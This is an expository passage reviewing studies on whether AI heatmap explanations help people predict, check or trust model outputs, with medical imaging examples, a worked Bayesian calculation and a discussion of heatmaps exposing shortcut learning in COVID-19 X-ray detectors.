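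In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes using a known part of each line. Highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that part, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 new graphs. They could not rely on medical knowledge or on recognizing an object, as people often can with photographs.

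Participants predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did well above chance. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used, so knowing where the evidence was did not always tell people what about it mattered.

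Experiments with visual puzzles support the same conclusion. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 100 people to find the missing panel of a pattern in each of ten puzzles. The heatmaps showed how the output of DCNet, a network for solving such puzzles, changed when parts of the picture were covered. Unlike plain attention maps, they were therefore based on an intervention.

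People who worked alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The groups that saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding a heatmap, a written explanation or probabilities to the answer made no significant difference. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 60%. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from heatmaps.

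In a smaller experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer, then an explanation in the form of either a heatmap or text. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Accuracy was similar after the explanation, at 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The published averages combine both kinds of explanation, so the rise in confidence may not be due to the heatmaps.

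Some readers may not know what a heatmap is meant to show. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, participants used the terms for heatmaps interchangeably with those for region relevance, a different type of explanation.

### Why a map on the right organ is reassuring

Suppose a model classifies a chest image as pneumonia and its heatmap highlights the lower left lung. The radiologist sees a hazy patch there and concludes that the model detected the same thing. But the heatmap could have highlighted the same area if the model's output had been "fluid", "collapsed tissue" or "normal". A heatmap shows a brightness for each location but not what the model detected there, so readers fill that in, usually from their own interpretation of the image.

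*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes this effect in interviews with radiologists who assessed cancer scans. Their confidence in the AI system rose when one type of explanation matched what they had observed, and fell when it exposed errors. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* discusses models that use photographs to predict whether a patient's airway will be hard to manage. It argues explicitly that a model is behaving credibly when its heatmap falls on the jaw, the neck and other anatomy that an expert would check. Such a heatmap is evidence against some shortcuts, but a model that looks at the jaw and misjudges it would also produce one.

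How much reassurance is justified depends on how often the map falls on the right organ when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its map falls on the right organ for 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. The probability that an answer is right, given a map on the right organ, is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.90}{0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.75} \approx 0.83$$

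The reassuring map raised the probability by only three percentage points. A map that highlights a different area would lower it to about 62%, so in this example an odd-looking map is much more informative than a reassuring one.

The ChestAId trial included advice that named the wrong disease in the right place. In two cases, the patient had air around one lung (a pneumothorax), but the advice was pneumonia in the lower lobe on the same side. Physicians made the correct diagnosis about as often when this advice came with a box (11 of 45 readings) as when it came with a comparison picture (15 of 70).

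A heatmap also doesn't show how certain the model is. One surgeon in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". The sharpness of the map doesn't show it either. Mann and colleagues found sharpness almost unrelated to correctness, and they advise against presenting it to users as a sign that an answer is trustworthy.

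Marking a region is more useful when the reader can check the answer there directly. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* tested CoExVQA, a system that answers questions about documents and draws a box around the location of its answer. With these explanations, participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones, and could often work out the correct answer from the explanation alone. That makes sense because someone who asks for the total on an invoice can read the number in the box and see whether it is the total, while an X-ray rarely allows such a simple check. Participants also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, but such statements are weak evidence of what people do at work.

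Cohen and colleagues found a similar benefit from written explanations that people could check. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people answered 72.5% correctly with these explanations and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone.

### How heatmaps have exposed shortcuts

The best argument for heatmaps is that they sometimes highlight something that should not matter, such as a label, the border of the picture or a medical device. A well-known example is DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's study of COVID-19 detectors. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that their methods included saliency maps, which are heatmaps that mark influential pixels. The detectors relied on side markers, annotations and image borders, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*. Measuring accuracy on images from the same hospitals would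 not have revealed this, because the shortcuts work there.

The detectors also failed on X-rays from new hospitals, which supports the suspicion that they had learned features specific to particular hospitals. But this failure doesn't prove that any one marker was responsible, since hospitals also differ in their patients and machines.

Covering the suspicious area is a more specific test. A researcher can paint over the label with the surrounding texture, run the model again, and compare the change in its prediction with the change from painting over an equally large area elsewhere. The researcher can also copy the label onto X-rays of healthy patients. If the model then starts predicting disease, the label alone can influence its prediction.

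To show that a model relies on part of an image, a test has to measure the change in the diagnosis, not just in the heatmap. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corner text on chest X-rays, the attention head they studied usually put less weight on the corner, but disabling that head did not confirm that the diagnosis depended on the text.

Developers can run such tests on hundreds of images before a hospital starts using a model. A clinician usually has one patient and one heatmap, and would need software that can cover part of the image and rerun the model.
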